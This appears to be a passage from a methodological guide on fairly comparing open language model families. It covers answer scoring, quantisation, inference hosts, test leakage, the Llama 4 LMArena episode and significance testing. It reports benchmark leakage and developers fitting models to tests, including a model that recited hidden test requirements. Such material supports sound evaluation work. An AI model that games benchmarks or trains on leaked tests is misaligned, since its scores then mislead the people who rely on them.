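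Hugging Face replaced the checker in February 2025. The new one, Math-Verify, looks for answers in several formats and tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal. The old one had rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1, and could not read many intervals and matrices. The team re-marked all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard, with these results, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025):

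- The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points.
- Qwen models' scores more than doubled.
- DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer inside a LaTeX box command that the old checker could not read.
- Nvidia's AceMath models took over the top of the mathematics ranking, with Qwen derivatives just below them.
- The top four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

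The old checker treated the families unevenly, which the average gain does not show. Comparing DeepSeek with a family that used the set phrase would have mostly measured a difference in phrasing.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) separates the effect of how a marker finds the answer from the effect of how it checks it. It applies three markers to the same saved answers from two Qwen3 models. The strictest looks only for a line beginning "Answer:", as the prompt requested. The next also accepts a boxed answer. The third, Math-Verify, reads boxed answers and recognises when two expressions are equal. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

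| Model and test | "Answer:" line only | Boxed answers too | Equal expressions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |

On MATH-500, the 14B model leads by 16.5 points under the strictest marker and trails by 6.4 under the next strictest. Accepting equivalent expressions adds about 20 points on MATH-500 but only about 3 on AIME, where every answer is a whole number that can be written in few ways.

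Training can change how a model formats its answers, which can distort the measured effect of the training on accuracy. After Qwen3-8B was retrained to write shorter reasoning, its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strictest marker but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. The retrained model often wrote a plain "Answer:" line, which Math-Verify sometimes failed to parse. A marker that accepted both formats scored the retrained model at about 96%, so the training had hardly changed its accuracy.

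A lenient marker can accept wrong answers. Math-Verify accepts x² − 2x + 1 when the correct answer is (x − 1)², which is right for most questions but wrong if the question asked for the expression to be factorised. A second language model can judge such cases, though it may also make errors. Epoch AI marks the same *MATH Level 5* answers with a text match, an equality check and a model, and uses the model's marks for its published charts.

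For OPT and LLaMA, the evaluator should save the full text of every answer, apply at least two markers to it, and read the answers on which the markers disagree. A marker that takes the last number in the text is a poor choice for base models, because that number may come from a question the model made up.

### Numerical precision

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, usually 16-bit, to fewer bits. A 4-bit integer has 16 possible values, so the software stores a scale for each small group of weights, often 128. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. If one weight in the group is as large as 7, the scale has to be about 1 and 0.34 becomes 0. Families whose weights contain more such outliers lose more accuracy. 8-bit formats have 256 possible values and lose much less accuracy.

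Most evidence suggests that 8-bit weights are nearly harmless. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises a study by Kurtic and colleagues with over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) caused no measurable loss, and 8-bit integers caused a loss of 1% to 3%. On agent tasks, however, *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that Meta's official FP8 version of Llama 4 Maverick did worse than the full-precision model, while FP8 versions of two small Qwen3 models did slightly better. Rounding should not improve a model, so something else in the setup may have differed.

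The loss from 4-bit quantization depends on the model family. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions. On MedMCQA, 4-bit weights lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by a relative 11.2%, from 17.8% to 15.8% on 1,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's by a relative 1.7%. The questions have four options, so even Llama's 16-bit score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the prompt or the marking. On MedQA, where the scores are more plausible, Llama lost 0.2 points and Qwen lost 0.7.

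*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that outside contributors found FP8 nearly lossless for the Swiss Apertus models, but that using one 4-bit format in the attention layers of the 8B model produced invalid numbers instead of probabilities. They attributed this to Apertus's unusual activation function, which amplified the rounding errors.

Long reasoning is more sensitive to quantisation than short answers are. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, quantised reasoning models with several methods and measured their accuracy and how much they wrote. The table gives results for two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on two Qwen3 models. Scores are averages over six reasoning benchmarks and three general ones.

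| Model and precision | Reasoning score | General score | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16-bit | 72.5 | 63.7 | |
| 4-bit AWQ | 73.2 | 63.3 | +8% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1 | 61.0 | +49% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 45.7 | 60.3 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B, 16-bit | 74.8 | 73.0 | |
| 4-bit AWQ | 74.1 | 71.7 | +14% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 74.7 | 71.3 | +19% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 68.4 | 68.7 | +33% |

Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Large differences are hard to dismiss, such as the bigger model's 22.7-point lead on reasoning with 3-bit AWQ, compared with 2.3 points at 16 bits.

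Models can't always be compared at the same precision. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, so its 117 billion parameters take up only 60.8 GB, according to Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025). When comparing it with a 16-bit model, it is reasonable to run each in the format its developer released and to state both formats, since the format can affect results. In *HindsightBench* (2026), one of the main measures for Qwen3.6-27B held up between FP8 and 4-bit weights but not between FP8 and 16-bit. OPT and LLaMA can both run at 16 bits, so they can be compared at the same precision.

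### Inference software and hosting companies

The same weights can behave differently in different software. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, written by a contributor to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes a test of Kimi K2 on 4,000 requests, some of which required a tool call. The model made about 1,290 valid calls through Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM. For security reasons, vLLM had dropped a setting it didn't recognise, so prompts lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. Kimi's template also mishandled empty messages, and vLLM's parser rejected calls whose labels were slightly irregular. After Moonshot corrected the template, the count rose to about 1,000. Moonshot's service also blocks calls to tools that the user hasn't offered, which vLLM did not do, so part of the remaining difference came from the service, not the model.

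Large open models need expensive hardware, so many evaluators pay a hosting company to run them. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times on AIME 2025 through each of eleven hosts. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. Azure had been using an old version of vLLM that ignored the request for high reasoning effort, so the model ran at the medium setting. Azure fixed this within days, and its score rose to 93.3%.

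Hosts still differed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives each host's accuracy as a percentage of a reference. Ten of 15 hosts reached 97% or more, while Together AI had 81% and Google Vertex 78%. Amazon had the highest score, 104%, although it had the lowest on the updated AIME chart in August 2025. The tests are different, but an old result for a host is a poor guide to its current quality.

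Epoch AI found even wider gaps for GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch's chart that the model scored about 80% on GPQA at two hosts and below 40% at two others. Some hosts refused requests when busy, returned empty answers or cut answers off below the advertised limit. Epoch deliberately marked a request wrong if it still failed after up to three retries, so the scores reflect the hosts' reliability as well as the quality of the answers. An evaluator who wants to compare models should rerun failed requests until they succeed.

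Differences can also be harmless, or may not show up in a benchmark score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled answers from hosts and from Meta's own weights, and tested statistically whether they came from the same distribution. The test found a mismatch for 11 of 31 Llama services in summer 2024. *DiFR* (2025) found that five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B diverged from a 16-bit reference by varying amounts, and notes that a different tokenizer or chat template could explain this just as well as heavy quantisation.

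Evaluators can avoid most of this by running both models on their own hardware with the same version of the same program, which is easy for OPT and LLaMA up to 13B. If they must use a host, they should first check that it reproduces a score the developer has published. Moonshot publishes such a test for Kimi models. The test includes AIME because long answers reveal faults that short benchmarks miss, and it takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

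### Reasoning models and their budgets

A reasoning model's score depends on how many tokens it is allowed to generate. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B used an average of 1,139 reasoning tokens per GSM8K problem and 21,307 per AIME problem. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needed a limit above 32,000 tokens for GPQA, and dropped hosts that did not allow it. Moonshot allows 98,304 tokens on AIME.

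The simplest way to match two reasoning models is to give both the same token limit. A generous limit compares their best performance but doesn't penalize a model for writing ten times as much as the other. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* notes that Kimi K2 Thinking writes many more tokens than most competitors for comparable results. With a tight limit, the score mostly reflects which model finishes in time. Equal token limits also allow different amounts of text for families with different tokenizers. The evaluator should always report the share of answers that reached the limit.

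Comparing models at equal cost is useful to a buyer, but prices vary by host. Artificial Analysis found that the same gpt-oss-120b task cost 7 cents at CoreWeave and 76 cents at Cerebras, which was twelve times faster. Running time on identical hardware is a more consistent measure, and it includes any extra time spent on longer reasoning. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to complete a reasoning benchmark with 4-bit weights and 285 seconds without them, even though the 4-bit weights should have produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

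The most informative option is to run each model at several token limits or effort settings and plot its score against the number of tokens it writes. For example, the shorter-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B matched the original's accuracy on MATH-500 with about 2,050 tokens per answer instead of 4,900. Comparing scores from a single run with a high limit would miss that difference in length.

*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) plots scores against reasoning length for a model at three precisions on AIME, GPQA and LSAT law-school questions. Scores rose with reasoning length, but more slowly at lower precision, and the 4-bit version did much worse at every length. Lian and colleagues found a smaller loss at 4 bits, so the curve has to be measured separately for each set of weights.

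### Naming the exact weights

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its rank on LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the model on LMArena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which the public could not download.

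LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The downloadable model ranked below several older rivals when LMArena added it.

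In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name included "Experimental". But readers had no notice that the rank did not apply to the weights they could download. Anyone who compared that rank with another open family's would have been judging Meta by a model that nobody outside the company could run.

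A model's name doesn't fully identify what was run, even without customisation. Moonshot's template fix changed the files published as Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, so two evaluators using that name a few weeks apart could get very different tool-calling results. Several people may also publish quantised copies of a model under similar names. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* handles this well by stating that its FP8 copy of Llama 3.3 came from AMD, since Meta had not published one.

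Each model's record should therefore give the publisher and full name of the download, the revision identifier of its files, the numerical format and who produced it, and the inference software version. For a hosted model, it should also give the host and the dates of the run.

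## Checking for leaked test questions and for chance differences

Even when two models answer the same questions under the same conditions, the gap between their scores can be misleading. One family's training data may contain more of the test questions (test leakage). The benchmark may also happen to include more questions that suit one model, so a different sample of similar questions would give a different gap.

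### How leakage differs between families

Leakage can distort comparisons by raising some families' scores more than others, because developers collect different text, stop collecting at different dates, and repeat some sources more than others. For OPT, Zhang and colleagues took Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, from the Pile, and added another book collection and news up to September 2021. Touvron and colleagues used Wikipedia from the summer of 2022, Project Gutenberg, and Books3, a part of the Pile that OPT's developers left out.

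LLaMA also trained on some of this text more than once. The 33B and 65B models went through Wikipedia 2.45 times and the books 2.23 times, but through most web pages only about once. The 7B and 13B models trained on the same mixture for fewer tokens, which works out to about 1.75 passes over Wikipedia and 1.6 over the books. OPT trained on 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 180 billion, or 1.7 passes on average. If OPT repeated its sources evenly, the two smaller LLaMA models went through Wikipedia about as many times as OPT did, and the two larger ones went through it more.

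A model predicts text from its training data better than similar new text, especially if the training data repeated it. Perplexity on Wikipedia or Gutenberg text therefore reflects both prediction and recall for both families, and the two can't be separated using the score alone. In the WikiText-2 figures that Shao and colleagues published, LLaMA's loss falls by 0.37 nats per token from 13B to 65B, while OPT's falls by only 0.08 from 13B to 66B. This difference may be partly due to recall, but it isn't proof, because the larger LLaMA models also trained on more text overall. A test on modern novels would probably favour LLaMA too, because Books3 contains many of them.

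Benchmark questions get into training data in several ways. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists web pages that quote the questions, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions.

Leaked test questions can raise a model's average score by about 11 points without producing the near-perfect scores that would reveal the leak. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three full copies of each benchmark, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while its AMC 2023 score stayed at 77.5%.

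### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test. OPT-175B predicted the ConvAI2 dialogues almost as well as models fine-tuned on them, so Zhang and colleagues suspected a leak. They searched OPT's corpus for the first conversation in the dataset and found no match, but this is weak evidence because they searched for only one conversation.

OPT-175B's results on ConvAI2's hidden test set, which the dataset's creators had never published, are stronger evidence against leakage. The model's perplexity was 10.7 on the hidden set and 10.8 on the public one. If leaked text had improved the public result, perplexity on the hidden set should have been clearly higher. The model's perplexity was 9.7 on Multi-Session Chat, a similar dataset released after the web crawl in OPT's corpus.

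In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index over 46 TB of text, including the whole Pile and DCLM-baseline, a 17 TB collection of filtered web pages. They cut each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted it as leaked if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the collection. The table gives the percentage of questions leaked in samples of up to 1,000 per benchmark.

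| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag, WinoGrande, HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the Pile, 72.5% of the leaked questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, as did 82.6% of those in DCLM-baseline.

These figures are only a rough guide to OPT and LLaMA. OPT used only part of the Pile, and one OpenBookQA match that Xu and colleagues show came from the arXiv papers, which OPT's developers had left out. LLaMA's data was 82% web pages, so its exposure may be closer to that of DCLM-baseline. If so, leakage would favour LLaMA on ARC-Challenge. At roughly similar training compute, LLaMA-13B led OPT-66B by 9.8 points on ARC-Challenge but only 4.7 on HellaSwag, which shows no leakage in either collection. Leakage could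 partly explain why the lead was larger on ARC-Challenge.

Exact search misses paraphrases and small changes in wording. The K2-Horizon team acknowledges the same limit in its own scan. The team looked for eight-token overlaps with the 18 benchmarks it reports and removed every document with an overlap score of 0.85 or higher. This scan would also miss a translated question.

### Getting a base model to recite the test

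Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can seldom search the data for test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a check that needs only the weights. The evaluator gives a base model some worked examples and a test question, then disables the settings that normally stop it after its answer, so it keeps writing questions in the same format. If it writes out other questions from the test word for word, with their options and correct answers, the test was almost certainly in its training data.

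The check covered four recent base models and 20 benchmarks. The three benchmark columns give the percentage of each test that the model recited.

| Model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
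| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE reproduced a spelling mistake ("examble") from one HumanEval problem. It drops from first place to last when its recited items count as wrong.

The adjusted score is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because the model might have solved some of the questions it recited anyway. ERNIE scored about 97% on the OpenBookQA questions it did not recite, and about 86% on those in GSM8K. Either it is a strong model that also trained on the tests, or the check missed some questions it had memorised. Finding no recited questions doesn't prove that a model never trained on the test. Matches can also occur without leakage. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, whose sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model can write one from the other.

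Someone comparing two families could run this check on both and drop any question that either model recites. Both models are then tested on the same questions, although too few may remain to be useful.

### Text and questions newer than the models

A test written after the models were trained cannot have leaked into their training data. LLaMA's latest dated source is from August 2022 and OPT's is from September 2021, so text written in 2023 or later is new to both. Tan and colleagues used text from July 2026 for the same reason. The text has to be newly written, not just newly published, because new pages often quote old ones. LLaMA may have a small advantage on recent subjects because its training data ends almost a year later than OPT's.

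Comparing old and new text shows how much of a lead might come from recall. If LLaMA led OPT by 0.10 bits per byte on Wikipedia articles from 2020 but by only 0.04 on articles first written in 2024 (invented figures), the smaller lead on new articles would suggest that LLaMA gained more from having trained on the older ones. New articles may be harder to predict, but that would affect both models.

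*Test of Time* (2025) describes comparing a model's accuracy on questions released before and after its training cutoff. Lower accuracy on the newer questions may mean that the older ones leaked into the training data, or only that the newer ones are harder. Testing a second model with a later cutoff helps to tell these explanations apart.

Benchmark authors can also keep the questions private. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers on Financial Touchstone, a set of questions about annual reports that its creator had kept off the public web until release. The study also compared models with different training cutoffs, in case some of the questions had leaked. Once such a benchmark is public, scores from models trained later need checking for leaks again.

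### Comparing a benchmark with a new twin

A twin benchmark is a new set of questions written to match an old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made one for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to GSM8K's in number of steps and size of answers.

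GSM1k seems to be about as hard as the original test, GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other testers solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.

The table shows accuracy for some of the base models and how the drop changed with a different prompt. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems.

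| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Python | 31.2 | 30.1 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 | −3.4 |

Zhang, Da and colleagues found that the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems than on the old ones at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. With the first prompt, Phi-1.5 leads CodeLlama-34B-Python by 1.2 points on the old problems and trails it by 2.7 on the new ones. A family-wide pattern is better evidence than any single model's result, because a single result can depend on the prompt. Llama-3-8B's drop almost disappears with the second prompt, while CodeLlama's appears only with that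 prompt.

A drop can have causes other than leakage. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.36). The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever checkpoint scores best. Leakage and both of these practices inflate the old score, and a twin is useful for comparing families because it exposes all three.

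A twin of GSM8K would be a poor choice for OPT. LLaMA-7B got only 11% on GSM8K and Pythia-12B under 4%, so weak models' scores have little room to drop. A twin of HellaSwag or ARC-Easy would be more informative.

MaxxBench applies the same idea to agents by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks from an older benchmark, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, so familiarity with the original tasks may not explain all of the drops.

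The evidence of leakage is more direct for Kimi. A task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, requires a four-part harmony but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

### Whether a three-point gap could be chance

Suppose that model A answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 530. The questions are a sample from all the similar questions that the benchmark's authors could have written. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the model's accuracy on that larger set. For a score p on n questions, it is

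SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is 1.58 points for each model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.58² + 1.58²) = 2.2 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 1.3. Two equally good models would show a gap this large about 18% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that B is better.

But the scores are not independent, because both models answered the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. The evaluator can count how often they disagreed:

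| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 440 | 60 |
| A wrong | 90 | 410 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference on each question (+1, 0 or −1 here) and then the standard error of the average difference. The variance is the share of questions on which the models disagree minus the square of the gap, or 0.150 − 0.0009 = 0.149. The paired standard error is √(0.149 / 1,000) = 1.2 points, so z = 2.5. A gap this large would now arise by chance about 1.4% of the time, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. A quicker way is to divide the difference between the two disagreement counts by the square root of their sum, (90 − 60) / √150, which gives nearly the same z.

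Pairing reduces the standard error only to the extent that the models get the same questions right and wrong. If only B had been right on 265 questions and only A on 235, the gap would still be 3 points, but the paired standard error would be 2.2 points, the same as for independent scores.

Published scores seldom allow a paired test. In Biderman and colleagues' results, Llama-2-7B leads Falcon-7B by 3.3 points on ARC-Challenge with answer-text scoring. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points, so z = 1.6 for the difference if the scores are treated as independent. A paired test on the per-question answers might show a clear lead or none.

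The same variance shows how many questions a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ with a 5% rate of false alarms, the evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the per-question difference. For a 3-point gap with the disagreement rate above, that is 1,300 questions, against about 4,350 if the models' answers were unrelated. Miller's own example, which uses probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks, arrives at 969. The correlation of 0.5 that it assumes actually implies a smaller variance (1/12, not 1/9), which would bring the number down to about 730.

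### Small test sets and grouped questions

Zhang and colleagues found that the scores of OPT and GPT-3 moved erratically with model size on CB (whether a text commits its author to a claim), WSC (what a pronoun refers to) and BoolQ. They attributed this to small validation sets, which they list as 56, 104 and 277 items. The table shows how much chance alone can move a score of 70% on sets of these sizes.

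| Items | One item is worth | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 (CB) | 1.8 points | 6.1 points | ±12.0 |
| 104 (WSC) | 1.0 | 4.5 | ±8.8 |
| 277 (listed for BoolQ) | 0.4 | 2.8 | ±5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.4 | ±2.8 |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 0.007 | 0.4 | ±0.8 |

A six-point rise or fall between neighbouring OPT sizes on CB is a difference of only three or four questions. If two models disagreed on 15 of CB's 56 questions, with one right and the other wrong each time, one model would have to be right on at least 12 of the 15, a lead of 16 points, for the difference to pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

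Chance explains the BoolQ results less well. The figure of 277 questions is probably a mistake, since BoolQ's validation set has 3,270 questions and 277 is the size of RTE's validation set, another task in the same collection. With 3,270 questions, chance could move a score by only a point or two. Zhang and colleagues' other explanation, that the models mostly give the more common answer, is more likely for BoolQ.

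A large test set can also contain less information than its size suggests if its questions are related. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads one passage may get several answers wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model on DROP when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 when grouping them by passage. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, grouping raised the error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. To compare two models on such a benchmark, the evaluator finds the difference between their scores on each question and subtracts the average difference. The evaluator then adds up the results within each group, squares each total and sums the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of questions.

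### Variation between questions and between runs

These standard errors describe how much a score would change with other questions of the same kind. A score can also change when a model answers the same questions again, because the software picks tokens at random. Biderman and colleagues distinguish this from the variation between questions, which lm-eval reports by default. lm-eval estimates the variation between questions by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random sets of the benchmark's questions, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varies.

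Log-likelihood scoring, the usual method for OPT and LLaMA, doesn't choose tokens at random, so five runs give nearly the same score. That doesn't mean the score is precise, because the questions are a sample.

For generated answers, Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Var = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] / K ) / n

Here x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, σ² is the variance between its attempts at one question, and K is the number of attempts. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Four attempts per question instead of one would then halve the total variance, and more attempts could remove at most two-thirds of it. On 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, ten attempts instead of one would cut the smallest gap that a comparison can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7. The evaluator has to average the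 attempts for each question before calculating the error, because treating them as 1,980 separate questions would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce this noise. At a temperature of 0, the model gets a question either always right or always wrong, even if it would otherwise answer it correctly 60% of the time. In the example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. But a single attempt at the original temperature also has a total variance of 1/4, so a temperature of 0 doesn't increase the total variance if the evaluator can run only one attempt per question. In that case, the earlier advice to use it for OPT and LLaMA still holds.

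### Many benchmarks at once

With a 5% threshold, two equally good models will appear to differ on about one benchmark in 20. Over 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 benchmarks, this raises the required z from about 2 to about 3.

In the GSM1k results for the second prompt, Zhang, Da and colleagues list 63 models, and 16 of them have a drop that passes the 5% threshold. If no model really did worse on the new problems, about three would pass by chance, so some of the drops must be real. Only two models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B and DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, still pass after the correction. The results are good evidence that some models had fitted GSM8K, but weaker evidence about which ones.

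Counting wins is also unreliable when there are few benchmarks. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense benchmarks with scores for both. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a 23% chance of LLaMA-13B winning at least five, assuming the benchmarks are independent and both models were scored the same way.

Averages depend on the weight given to each test. Pooling all the questions would make MMLU's 14,042 far outweigh CB's 56, while averaging the benchmark scores gives each CB question the weight of about 250 MMLU questions. Averaging by benchmark is more common, but it can count related tests several times. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a suite with 20 entries, four of which test programming, and two of those four (HumanEval and HumanEval+) use the same problems. If all the entries have equal weight, dropping HumanEval alone would reduce MiMo's loss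 from recited questions from 5.0 points to 1.4, about the same as for the two models with little leakage.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the comparison between LLaMA and OPT. LLaMA-7B beats OPT-66B by an average of 5.6 points over ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU and HumanEval. Leaving out MMLU and HumanEval, where OPT scores near the floor, reduces the lead to 2.5 points. When two models are closer, the choice of benchmarks can change which one leads. Llama-3-8B leads LLaMA-65B by 2.6 points on MMLU but trails it by 2.3 points on the average of MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

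Biderman and colleagues call this problem the "benchmark lottery", a term from a 2021 paper. Whoever chooses the tests partly decides which model wins, and popular leaderboards then encourage developers to optimise for those tests. It is safer to settle on the benchmarks and the averaging rule before running either model, and to publish the individual scores beside the average. It also helps to leave out each benchmark in turn and see whether the leader changes.

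### What others need to repeat the comparison

Biderman and colleagues recommend releasing the exact evaluation code, because a written description nearly always omits something that affects the score. Besides the prompts, the test settings and the revision identifiers of the weights, which earlier sections covered, the record for a comparison of two families should include:

- the evaluation code, with the harness version
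- the version of each benchmark and the identifiers of the questions used, with reasons for any exclusions
- each model's output on every question, with the option log-likelihoods or the full generated text, and the mark
- the number of questions and groups for each benchmark, and the paired difference with its standard error
- the leakage checks and their results, including those that found nothing

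Per-question outputs are the hardest item to reconstruct later. With them, anyone can run a paired test or remove questions that turn out to have leaked. They take up little space, since two models tested on 20 benchmarks of 1,000 questions with ten prompts produce 400,000 records. lm-eval has an option that saves them automatically.

Publishing these files on the web can leak the benchmark if they include test questions and correct answers. To reduce this risk, evaluators can list the questions by identifier and put any text that quotes them in an encrypted archive, with the password in the accompanying notes.

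## Comparing truthfulness, bias and toxicity

Developers also test whether base models repeat popular falsehoods, prefer stereotypes or write insults. Scores on these tests are harder to compare across families than knowledge scores, because a better language model can do worse on them.

### Multiple-choice TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3's answer was that you may develop arthritis. In the multiple-choice version, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of several true and false reference answers. The score is the true answers' share of the total probability. If the true answers have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 and the false ones 0.006 and 0.001, the score is 0.003 / 0.010, or 30%.

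Ruan and colleagues list these scores for their base models, and some of them are below. Column headings give approximate sizes.

| Family | 0.15B | 1–2B | 7B | 13B | 30–40B | 65–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 42.9 | 38.7 | 35.1 | 34.1 | – | 35.4 |
| Pythia | 44.3 | 38.9 | 35.2 | 33.0 | – | – |
| Falcon | – | 36.0 | 34.3 | – | 41.7 | – |
| LLaMA | – | – | 34.3 | 39.5 | 42.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen1.5 | – | 39.4 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 59.6 |

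OPT's truthfulness score falls from 125M to 13B parameters and recovers slightly at 66B, while LLaMA's rises with each increase in size. Which family looks more truthful depends on the size tested. OPT leads by 0.8 points at 7B, and LLaMA leads by 5.4 at 13B and 8.0 at the largest size.

The scoring method is unlikely to explain the reversal, because all these scores follow the Open LLM Leaderboard's settings. Lin and colleagues had predicted OPT's pattern, reasoning that a model trained to imitate web text should get better at imitating common mistakes as it grows. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, to check that the style of the questions wasn't confusing larger models. Larger models did better on the edited questions.

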